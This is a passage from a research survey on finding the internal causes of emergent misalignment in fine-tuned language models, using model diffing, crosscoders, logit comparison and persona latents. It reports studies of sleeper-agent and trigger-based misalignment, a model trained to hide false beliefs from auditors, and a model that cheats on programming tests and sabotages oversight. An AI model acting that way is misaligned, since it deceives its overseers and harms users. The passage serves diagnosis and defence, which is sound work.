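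As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned to respond to the tag, yet Claude flagged 17% of the features that changed direction, a higher share than in the real experiment. Steering with the flagged features never produced the behaviour, and many of them were active on single words in the new text, such as "HATE". Adding the text had been enough to change the dictionary, so an investigator who stopped at the list of changed features would have found plausible causes for a behaviour the model didn't have.

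Even a difference that comes from the model may be superficial. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether their features reflect changes in how a model processes information or only in how it represents it. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) addresses processing more directly by learning a sparse approximation of how fine-tuning changed the computation in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Every feature corresponds to a fine-tuning change by construction, but the method can only compare a model with its own fine-tuned version.

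### What narrow training leaves behind

There is no complete list of the effects of chat training, so nobody can say how many a method missed. To measure how well a method works, researchers make a known change by training a model on a narrow topic, then test whether the method can identify the topic without access to the training data.

The largest such test used 33 altered models, built from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, such as bad advice about baking cakes, and some had become broadly misaligned after training on dangerous medical, financial or sporting advice. Others played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had come to love cats through training on number sequences. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, needed no trained dictionary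 at all. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), has three steps:

1. Run the original and altered models on 10,000 random web texts and average the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.
2. Translate each average difference into words, by inserting it into a prompt that makes a model name the token it resembles.
3. Add the difference to the altered model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

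Researchers took a model trained on risky financial advice and measured how its activations differed from the original model's on the first few tokens of random web pages. They then steered the trained model with that difference and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Its answer began by suggesting that the user triple the risk to make returns. The web page tokens have nothing to do with finance, so the training had left a constant bias in the activations.

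An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. With the ADL results and five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad topic for 91% of them. An agent with 50 questions and no ADL results did so for 39%. Both agents had more trouble with details, and the agent with ADL scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without it.

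The bias appears to be a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes constantly. Mixing in ordinary text removes most of the bias. One part ordinary text to ten parts narrow data already weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Broad chat training left few or no traces.

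Minder's team therefore treats the high success rate partly as a warning that these altered models are unrealistically easy to diagnose. A method that works on them may fail on a model from a normal training run.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Ordinary crosscoders struggle even with these easy cases. A narrow fine-tune changes activations only slightly and on few texts, so a feature that captures the change removes little reconstruction error and seldom wins a slot. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models and add a term to the loss for the difference itself:

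‖(b − a) − Σᵢ fᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)‖².

The sum includes only the reserved features, so the shared features cannot account for the change. The researchers also collect 100,000 answers from each model and run all of them through both models to make the change easier to see.

They tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten altered models of the same kinds as in the ADL study. For each model, they took the three reserved features with the highest decoder-norm scores and checked them by steering and by reading the texts that activated them most. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature tied to the trained behaviour in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features, the remedy Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed, succeeded on six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each by the paper's count, although its list for one of them has five.

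Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model. Every feature had almost equal decoder lengths in the two copies, and none passed the steering test. This is good evidence that the method doesn't produce false differences.

Some of the ten successes are more convincing than others. In the model that expressed a love of cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on answers to general questions, and steering the original model made it express affection for all kinds of animals. The researchers also knew what each model had been trained on when they judged success. In a separate test, an AI grader that wasn't given the topic scored Delta-Crosscoder's results about as highly as ADL's for false facts and emergent misalignment. It scored them lower for the cat model, where ADL's agent had the advantage of asking follow-up questions.

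Steering with some of the recovered directions also changed the original model's behavior. The model correctly disagreed when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when steered. A direction with a high decoder-norm score can therefore still affect the original model.

### Reading the output scores

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' logits rather than their activations. Logits are the scores a model gives every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 3 multiplies its odds by about 20. If training did this to "cake" in a text about tax law, the chance of "cake" coming next might rise from one in a million to about 20 in a million. Nobody reading the outputs would notice, but subtracting the original model's logits from the altered model's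 shows the change clearly.

The researchers recommend running both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. They list the 100 tokens whose logits training raised most at each of these 30,000 positions, then count how often each token appears across the lists. The most frequent tokens indicate what the model was trained on. A second version groups tokens whose logits tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, it produced one group for baking, one for code, and one of capitalised word fragments that came from the headings of the training documents.

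Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on altered models whose training data contained up to twice as much ordinary text as narrow text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio of the two and helped the AI agent more.

The researchers also tried Diff Mining on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that was meant to resist auditing. Other researchers had given it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide them. One pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models favour recipes that include chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. But the researchers already had a list of the beliefs to match the tokens against. "Aluminum", "iron" and "calcium" matched a belief that reward models favour answers that quote atomic numbers. An investigator without the list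 would have known to ask about chemical elements, but not what to look for in the answers. The choice of text also matters. Tokens related to a belief about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

Diff Mining uses logits, which are outputs, so it gathers behavioural evidence and cannot locate a mediator. That may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to find the training origin, since a list of suspicious words is a good start for searching a dataset. Methods that look inside the model take extra work, which is justified only if they outperform Diff Mining. ADL did not outperform it on diluted training data.

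### From altered models to production training

A production update such as the one to GPT-4o combines many kinds of data and several rewards, and any bad examples may be a small part of the data. Studies of emergent misalignment, Goodfire notes, usually train on datasets in which every example is bad. When Goodfire mixed good medical advice with the bad, misalignment still occurred but was much rarer. To counter this, Goodfire amplifies the difference between the two models' logits during text generation, which makes rare misbehaviour common enough to see. The method has also been used on commercial models. Kocher and colleagues cite a section on it in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

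The evidence for diffing is more mixed on real chat training than on altered models. The BatchTopK crosscoder found readable and causally relevant features in Gemma, so diffing can still work after broad training. But those features explain the difference between a base model and a chatbot, which is large and mostly intended. None of these studies shows that diffing can pick out one unwanted tendency among thousands of intended changes in a leading model, and the weak results on diluted data suggest that it would often fail.

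A developer can make models easier to compare by saving more versions during training. Diffing works well in narrow cases, and comparing a model before and after adding a single reward signal is closer to those cases than comparing the base model with the finished one. The developer also learns which stage to look at. However, each stage requires an extra comparison, and a fault that needs two changes together will show up only in the comparison for the second change.

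## Tracing emergent misalignment to persona features

Model diffing works best after narrow training, which can make a model misbehave far outside the topic of its training data. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to Nature Asia's summary, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, the fine-tuned model proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice.

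*Emergent Misalignment*, the original 2025 paper, narrows down the cause with two variations of the experiment. In the first, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Fine-tuning on this version did not cause broad misalignment, so insecure code in the answers is not enough on its own. In the second, a model that learned to write insecure code only after a trigger became broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong. The paper leaves a full explanation to future work.

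One possible explanation is that the model learns what sort of character is answering. Someone who slips security flaws into an unsuspecting user's code is malicious or careless, but someone who supplies flawed code for a class is a helpful teacher. If the model already learned to represent malicious characters during pretraining, fine-tuning may only have to make one of them more active, and the model would then show the rest of that character's behaviour too.

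### Ten latents out of 2.1 million

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that training data other than insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. For each of eight other fields, including health, law, finance and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grader model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

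The original GPT-4o scored 0%, and training on correct answers did not make it misaligned. The copy trained on insecure code scored 20%. Copies trained on bad advice about health, science, maths or car maintenance scored between 56% and 71%. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage on average than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to catch by skimming the data.

Two further experiments suggest that training brought out something the model already had. In the first, the researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The model still became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information about how a malicious character talks than thousands of written answers do. Its written reasoning sometimes named a character, such as a "bad boy persona" or DAN, a character from well-known jailbreaks.

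In the second, they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This counts against the rival explanation in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety alignment, because this version had little alignment to erode. In the reinforcement learning experiments, however, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it.

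To look for the characters inside GPT-4o, Wang's team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the base model. They used the base model because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. The same dictionary then described GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and the search went as follows:

1. Run both models on the 44 questions, and subtract each latent's average activation before fine-tuning from its average afterwards.
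2. Keep the 1,000 latents that increased most, and number them by rank.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of them, by adding a vector 40% as long as a typical activation.
4. Take the 40 latents that cause the most misalignment, and find the highest strength for each that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
5. Keep the ten strongest, and test whether subtracting them makes the fine-tuned models behave better.
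6. Read the texts that activate these ten most, and name them.

The strongest was latent #10. Steering the original model with it raised the misalignment score from 0% to 57%, about as much as fine-tuning on bad advice did. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious people, such as wartime pilots joking about the mansions they had shot at. Steering with it made GPT-4o talk like a comic-book villain, and the team named it the toxic persona latent. Most of the next-strongest latents were related to sarcasm.

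The number 10 means that nine other latents' activations increased more during fine-tuning, yet none of those nine made the final ten. The change in activation was enough to narrow 2.1 million latents to 1,000, but steering was needed to find the ones that mattered for misalignment.

### A mediator or a label

The latent is active on toxic text, and the steering results are strong evidence that it helps produce toxicity rather than only detecting it. Wang and colleagues also have evidence that it represents a character more than a harmful topic. Some jailbreak prompts tell the model to play an unrestricted character, while others disguise the request, for example as historical research. Given one random prompt of each kind, the latent's peak activation was higher on the character prompt 93% of the time.

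They also found a reason for training to strengthen the toxic persona latent. When they steered the original model with this latent, the model's loss fell on every dataset of wrong answers and rose on almost every dataset of correct ones. If steering doubles the probability of a wrong answer, for instance, the loss on that answer falls by ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on wrong answers can therefore reduce the loss by making the latent more active, even if nothing else in the model changes.

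Researchers could still have fitted the latent, as a description, to a model they already knew was misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned version of the model exists, which makes a cause found this way much harder to dismiss as a description fitted afterward. It then compares interventions on those directions with interventions on random sets of the same size.

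The OpenAI experiments don't show how much of the misalignment passes through latent #10 in a fine-tuned model without steering. Wang's team subtracted a fixed amount at every token, which can push the latent well below its original level. A stricter test would set the latent to the value it had on the same text before fine-tuning, then measure how much misalignment remained. The steering was also strong, so it may have worked through a mechanism that the fine-tuned model never uses on its own. The 10% limit on incoherence doesn't rule this out.

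The change in the latent's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the nine fields. However, these models were all trained on similar data, and the researchers had ranked the latents on some of the same models, so two other results are better evidence that the latent can detect misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, the latent's activation rose noticeably with only 5% bad examples, whereas the misalignment score stayed at zero until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active than normal in a copy of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That copy scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions, but it sabotaged oversight in 46% of test scenarios, compared with 23% for a copy trained on honest solutions.

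A low reading doesn't rule out misalignment. Some models that Wang's team fine-tuned on human-written data gave slightly misaligned and often garbled answers, even though the latent was not very active in them. The team think this is a different problem from emergent misalignment, and they may well be right, but a developer would want to know about both.

### Whether one feature is enough

The toxic persona latent can produce roughly the right amount of misalignment, but the behaviour is not the same. The OpenAI team tested steered and fine-tuned models on a wider set of prompts, with these results, in percent:

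| Model | Overall misalignment | Illegal recommendations | Factual errors | Satirical or absurd answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered with toxic persona (#10) | 57 | 54 | 0 | 1 |
| Steered with sarcastic advice (#89) | 43 | 76 | 0 | 18 |
| Steered with sarcasm and satire (#31) | 38 | 43 | 22 | 39 |
| Steered with sarcasm in fiction (#55) | 23 | 78 | 18 | 59 |
| Trained on obviously wrong health advice | 60 | 96 | 84 | 4 |
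| Trained on subtly wrong health advice | 60 | 84 | 83 | 0 |
| Trained on insecure code | 20 | 14 | 12 | 2 |

The models trained on wrong health advice got facts wrong in more than 80% of cases, but the toxic persona latent caused no factual errors, and none of the ten latents caused them in more than 22% of cases. If the researchers had looked only at the overall score, they could have concluded that a single latent explained the whole failure. The factual errors need another explanation, perhaps the direct effect of learning to give wrong answers.

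The mixture of active latents also depends on the training data. Training on obviously wrong advice tends to activate two of the sarcasm latents, and training on subtly wrong advice activates one for understatement. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also give more absurd answers, which is consistent with the sarcasm latents being active. But Wang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and say they have a limited understanding of how the latents produce particular behaviours.

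They had also looked only at latents that increased. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) covers the 1,000 that decreased most. The one that decreased most, latent #−1, is most active on clear, instructional writing like that in consumer guides, and on the token that starts the assistant's turn. OpenAI calls it the assistant persona latent. When the researchers added it back, every misaligned model dropped below 1% for both misalignment and incoherence. The other latents that improved behaviour all made the answers less coherent.

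However, subtracting many of these latents from the original GPT-4o made it misaligned only to a limited extent. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as drivers of the behaviour and the assistant features as protection against it. This distinction is useful for diagnosis because a successful repair need not act on the cause of the problem. Retraining on a few hundred good examples also removes most of the misalignment, and it need not act on the cause either.

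The comparison between drivers and protectors isn't entirely fair, because the researchers picked the persona latents that were best at making a good model bad and the assistant latents that were best at making bad models good. Some asymmetry would have been likely even if the two groups played similar roles.

### Attribution instead of activation difference

Ranking latents by how much they changed may pick out ones that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and it requires a closely related model that behaves well. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) try to avoid both problems by estimating how much each latent contributed to a particular bad answer.

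Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the direction of a latent, with length 1. Let L be the loss on a particular answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. If the latent helped to produce the answer, replacing its projection with the average value should make the answer less likely and so raise the loss. The exact change is

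ΔL = L(with projection ā · d) − L(with projection a · d).

Computing this for 2 million latents would take 2 million separate runs. The shortcut is a first-order Taylor approximation, which estimates a function's change as its slope multiplied by the size of the step. Let g be the gradient, meaning the list of slopes of L with respect to each entry of a. The slope of L along d is then g · d. The step, from the actual projection to the average one, is (ā − a) · d. Multiplying them gives

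ΔL ≈ (g · d) × ((ā − a) · d) = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

The right-hand side is the latent's attribution. The gradient doesn't depend on the latent, so the researchers can compute it once and reuse it for every latent in the dictionary.

Suppose a model has refused a harmless request, and its activation is again (5, 2, 5). The projection onto the earlier refusal direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 7. If the average projection is 2 and the gradient is (−0.1, 0.3, −0.05), the slope along the refusal direction is −0.06 − 0.04 = −0.1, and the attribution is 0.1 × (7 − 2) = 0.5. Reducing refusal to its average level should therefore multiply the probability of this answer by about e^(−0.5), or 0.61. A latent gets a high attribution only if it is unusually active and pushes the model towards the answer.

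Dupre la Tour and Mossing then repeat the calculation for a good answer that the same model gave to the same prompt, and subtract the result. Suppose the slope for the good answer is 0.06. Its attribution is −0.06 × 5 = −0.3, and the difference is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. Because the two answers share a prompt, the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. The attributions of latents that are active merely because of the topic therefore tend to cancel. The researchers average the differences over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of answers.

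The approximation is poor when the slope changes between the two projections. If the latent is so active that small changes to it make no difference, the slope and the attribution are both close to zero, even though removing the latent entirely might change the answer. The researchers therefore use attribution to choose candidates, which they then test by steering.

Researchers tested latent attribution on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and they collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers from it. The other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs. For each model, they compared the 100 latents that had the highest attribution differences to the 100 whose activations differed most from those of a separate, aligned model. More of the latents chosen by attribution could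 steer the models towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

The same latent ranked first on the attribution list in both cases. Steering with it also increased each behaviour more than steering with any other latent on either list. It raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. In web text it is most active on long, angry political arguments, and steering with it produces incendiary and often violent rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the provocative feature.

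Agreeing too readily with users and wanting to rule the world may share a mediator. If so, one diagnosis could apply to both failures, which a developer would otherwise treat separately. A more mundane explanation is that the latent makes any answer more extreme, and that an extreme answer to a user's shaky belief often counts as validation. Strong steering can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would be to reduce the latent slightly in the validating model and see whether it starts to disagree with users or just agrees more calmly.

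The result also makes it seem less likely that the toxic persona latent is the only right explanation. A different selection method, applied to a different failure, ranked a different latent first. Both latents are plausible mediators, but a developer who called either one the cause of misalignment would be going beyond the evidence.

### Where the features come from

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open-weight models and then looked for where the features came from. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and compared it with a control copy trained on good answers from the same field. They picked about 30 features per model whose descriptions sounded relevant, from the 200 that increased most in each field, and steered the model with each one. About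 20% of these features caused misalignment.

| Model | Misalignment after fine-tuning | Strongest single feature | Misalignment when steered with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21–27% | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |

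They also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, taken from the same most-increased features. The best readable results averaged 0.2% misalignment or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the features they picked. This is good evidence that what a feature represents matters.

But subtracting the features that were most effective at causing misalignment did not always correct it. Subtracting the top feature in Qwen or in Gemma 2 failed to repair the fine-tuned models across all three fields. The fine-tuned models' misalignment evidently doesn't depend on those features.

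Vetter's team wanted to find where the features came from, but the developers of these models keep their pretraining data private. The team instead took a million web documents from an open corpus and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The documents that most strongly activated the villain features were fan pages about fictional characters and stories of domination. Those that most strongly activated the sarcasm features covered many subjects and shared only a mocking tone, so filtering the training data by topic would miss most of them.

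The team then tested whether such documents can cause misalignment. For three of the features, they took the top documents, had a language model write a matching user request for each, and fine-tuned models on 1,000 or 500 of the resulting pairs. This mostly made the models incoherent. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a Gemma 3 model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, and less than 10% of its answers were incoherent. The new pairs also caused misalignment in a model other than the one whose feature was used to select the documents.

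Random documents rewritten in the same way gave 4.0% in Gemma 3, so the content of the selected documents does matter. Vetter and colleagues conclude that this content accounts for most of the effect. The figures support this for Gemma 3, where the selected documents add 6.4 of the 10.4 points. In Gemma 2 they add only 2.5 of the 6.3 points, and the rewriting explains the rest. The researchers can't yet tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style is responsible for the effect of rewriting.

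Villain stories activate the persona features, but that doesn't prove they taught the models those personas. The direct test would be to pretrain a model without the stories, which the team could not afford. The team suggests that pretraining creates the persona and fine-tuning only attaches it to the assistant. If so, a next model that learns from similar web text will probably acquire similar personas, however its developer fine-tunes it. The developer would get more from finding the bad advice in the fine-tuning data, which is a smaller set to search than the pretraining data.

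### Causes nobody has named

Emergent misalignment is an easy case to diagnose, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, and they had questions that reliably brought it out and a grader that could detect it. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow.

They steered with latents before interpreting them, so they didn't need to name the cause in advance and could find latents that nobody would have suspected. For example, steering with a latent for scathing reviews of films and restaurants barely raised overall misalignment but made GPT-4o rank job applicants' résumés incorrectly in 77% of tests. Vetter's team interpreted features first and steered only with those that sounded suspicious, so they would probably have passed over this one.

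Investigators using the OpenAI method have to know which behaviour they are looking for, since the 44 questions were chosen to elicit it. Wang's team also tried the first step without those questions, ranking latents by how much they changed on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd. An investigator who didn't know what was wrong could have found them by reading a hundred descriptions. But two of the ten latents fell out of the top 1,000, and the investigator could not have tested any of them by steering without knowing which behaviour to grade. Attribution has the same limit, because someone has to sort the answers into good and bad.

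An autoencoder can also lack a latent for the cause of the misbehavior. OpenAI trained its autoencoder on the base model, so a concept that first appeared during fine-tuning would be split between existing latents or left in the error term. Crosscoders might find such a concept, and both teams mention them as a next step.

Emergent misalignment may come from a general loss of ability rather than from a feature. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They have models answer a questionnaire about morals while playing different characters, then measure how much the answers vary between characters and within each one. Such a loss wouldn't necessarily appear in a list of latents that became more or less active, and a researcher could still find a toxic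 persona latent in the damaged model and mistake it for the whole explanation.

Costa and Vicente suggest repeating the harmful fine-tuning while also training the model to keep its characters' original questionnaire answers, which could distinguish between the two accounts. If the assistant still turns harmful while the other characters stay distinct, the persona account can explain the misalignment without any collapse.

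## Whether different fine-tunes and model families share the same internal cause

A developer who finds a toxic persona latent in one model will want to know whether to expect it in the next. Researchers often report that misaligned models share an internal cause, but this can mean four different things, each with its own consequences for the next generation:

| Claim | What it would mean for the next generation |
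|---|---|
| Fine-tunes of one base model share a direction | A direction found in one fine-tune works in others, provided they start from the same weights |
| They also share the components that write the direction | The developer knows which parts of the network to watch or edit, again only on the same weights |
| The direction existed before fine-tuning | Cleaning the fine-tuning data leaves the direction in place, and other bad data could bring it out again |
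| Unrelated model families have a counterpart | A model with new weights probably has one too, but researchers would have to find it afresh |

Researchers have the most evidence about fine-tunes of a single base model, which helps least when a developer is about to train new weights.

### One direction in several fine-tunes

The best-known evidence comes from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on harmful advice using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. They then extracted a direction by taking the difference between one fine-tune's average activations on its misaligned answers and on its aligned answers.

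In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Nadaf reports that ablating one direction at every layer cut one fine-tune's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating the same direction in two other fine-tunes of the same model, trained on different data with different LoRA settings, removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment. Directions extracted separately from the different fine-tunes had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in all but four layers.

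Nadaf argues that this convergence is weaker evidence than it looks. The datasets differed, but every fine-tune was a small update to the same released model. If that model already had a direction that made bad advice more likely, each fine-tune could reduce its loss by using that direction. The fine-tunes would then agree because they share a base model, and fine-tunes of another model might reduce their loss in a different way.

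Nadaf measured how similarly three published fine-tunes of this model had shifted its activations, and got a score of 0.90. Random adapters on the same model scored 0.11, so sharing a starting model isn't enough to produce this agreement. So training on bad advice did push all three models in the same direction, but it's an open question whether it would do the same to a different model.

### When siblings disagree

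The three published fine-tunes all learned from advice, on medicine, finance or extreme sports. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried other kinds of data on two larger models, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They also rewrote some datasets as code while keeping the content. For example, a question about blood donation became a function to complete. They then compared the directions from pairs of fine-tunes:

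| Base model | Training data of the two fine-tunes | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

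The medical comparison in Qwen is the most informative, because only the format changed and the similarity still fell to 0.46. Much of the convergence among advice datasets may therefore come from the advice format they share.

Li's team also tried to transfer a fix between sibling models. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model more than tripled it, to 15.28%. A developer who assumed that siblings share a cause would therefore have made the misalignment worse. These three rates don't show whether ablating an arbitrary direction at that layer would also have done harm.

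The training method matters too. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the usual 6,000 examples of insecure code with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. After LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The LoRA update was 3.7 times as concentrated along the misalignment direction as a random update would be, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning.

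Drake and Eberstadt think that a small LoRA adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing direction that happens to help, whereas full fine-tuning has room for the separate skill. The method made little difference with bad medical advice, which led to misalignment in 25% of answers with LoRA and 22% with full fine-tuning. Even with this data, ablating a fully fine-tuned model's own direction only reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%, so the rest probably has another cause.

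So two fine-tunes of the same model on the same data can differ in whether they use the direction. The experiments by Soligo's team and by Nadaf both used LoRA, so their results may not apply when a developer updates all of a model's weights.

### Shared attention heads

Two models could have the same direction in their activations but produce it with different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this on three LoRA fine-tunes of the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on the same three kinds of bad advice. They looked at attention heads, the 16 separate units that make up each of this model's attention layers.

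For each fine-tune, they extracted a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of good and bad answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tune into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards that direction at layer 23. They used these measurements to rank the 368 heads in the layers before layer 23.

Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If each top five were drawn independently at random from the 368 heads, the expected number common to all three would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. But the top fives aren't independent, because all three fine-tunes started with the same heads from the same model.

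To test whether the heads matter for behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with those of the original model. They did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. These are the resulting misalignment rates:

| Fine-tune | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
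| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the misalignment in the finance and sports models. In the medical model, more than half of the misalignment remained, which means much of its cause is outside those heads.

They also tested whether the three common heads do the same job in each model, by copying their outputs from one fine-tune to another. They measured each model's preference for a bad answer over a good one, as the difference in average log-probability per token. The finance model's preference was 0.013. It fell to −0.107 with the original model's heads and recovered to −0.037 with the medical model's heads. The share of the effect that the medical heads restored is

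(−0.037 + 0.107) / (0.013 + 0.107) = 0.58,

or 0.59 when averaged prompt by prompt. The other five transfers restored between 0.83 and 1.19 of the effect. The heads are therefore only partly interchangeable, at least between the medical and finance models.

The study is small, with only nine prompts in the replacement and transfer tests. The medical fine-tune wrote all the answer pairs, which may have made the three directions look more alike than they are. The comparison also omits insecure-code fine-tunes, the case where Li's team found that directions diverge. If a developer builds the next generation on the same pretrained weights, these heads would be a sensible first place to look. In a network with new weights, researchers cannot infer a head's function from its position.

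### A structure older than the fine-tune

Soligo's team extracted their direction from a model that was already misaligned, so they could only infer that it had existed earlier. Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model generate an answer under neutral instructions, then ran that answer back through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. Because the answer was the same both times, the difference in activations over its words reflects the system prompt's description of the writer.

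Nadaf repeated this with 12 questions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four strongest directions per field, which together span a subspace. The subspaces of two fields overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means identical. The expected overlap for random subspaces is about 0.0008 (4/5,120), because this model's activations have 5,120 entries.

The next step was to test whether fine-tuning uses this structure. In these runs, Nadaf worked with a version of the subspace extracted separately at three layers:

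- Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%.
- Adding it to the original model, with no fine-tuning at all, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. A random vector of the same length produced none.
- Removing it from a model that had already gone through the harmful fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

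Because Nadaf fixed the subspace in advance, these results are the best evidence that the structure comes first. But the model that never became misaligned also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have blocked the ability to play any bad adviser, which is broader than the cause of misalignment. The 36% figure is more relevant to diagnosing a finished model, but it leaves most of the misalignment unexplained.

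Nadaf found that code fully shares the common structure, but Li's team found an insecure-code direction that has almost nothing in common with the medical one. Both results can be right, because Nadaf told a model that a reckless person was writing about code, while Li's team trained a model on bad code. A model can represent a reckless programmer and still learn to write insecure code without using that representation.

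Li and colleagues doubt that a general evil persona explains emergent misalignment. In their fine-tuned models, harmful answers were most common on prompts whose activations in the original model were close to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only told to be evil showed almost no such correlation on average, but individual models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, so the contrast is less clear than the averages suggest. The finding still suggests that the training data determines on which prompts a pre-existing tendency appears.

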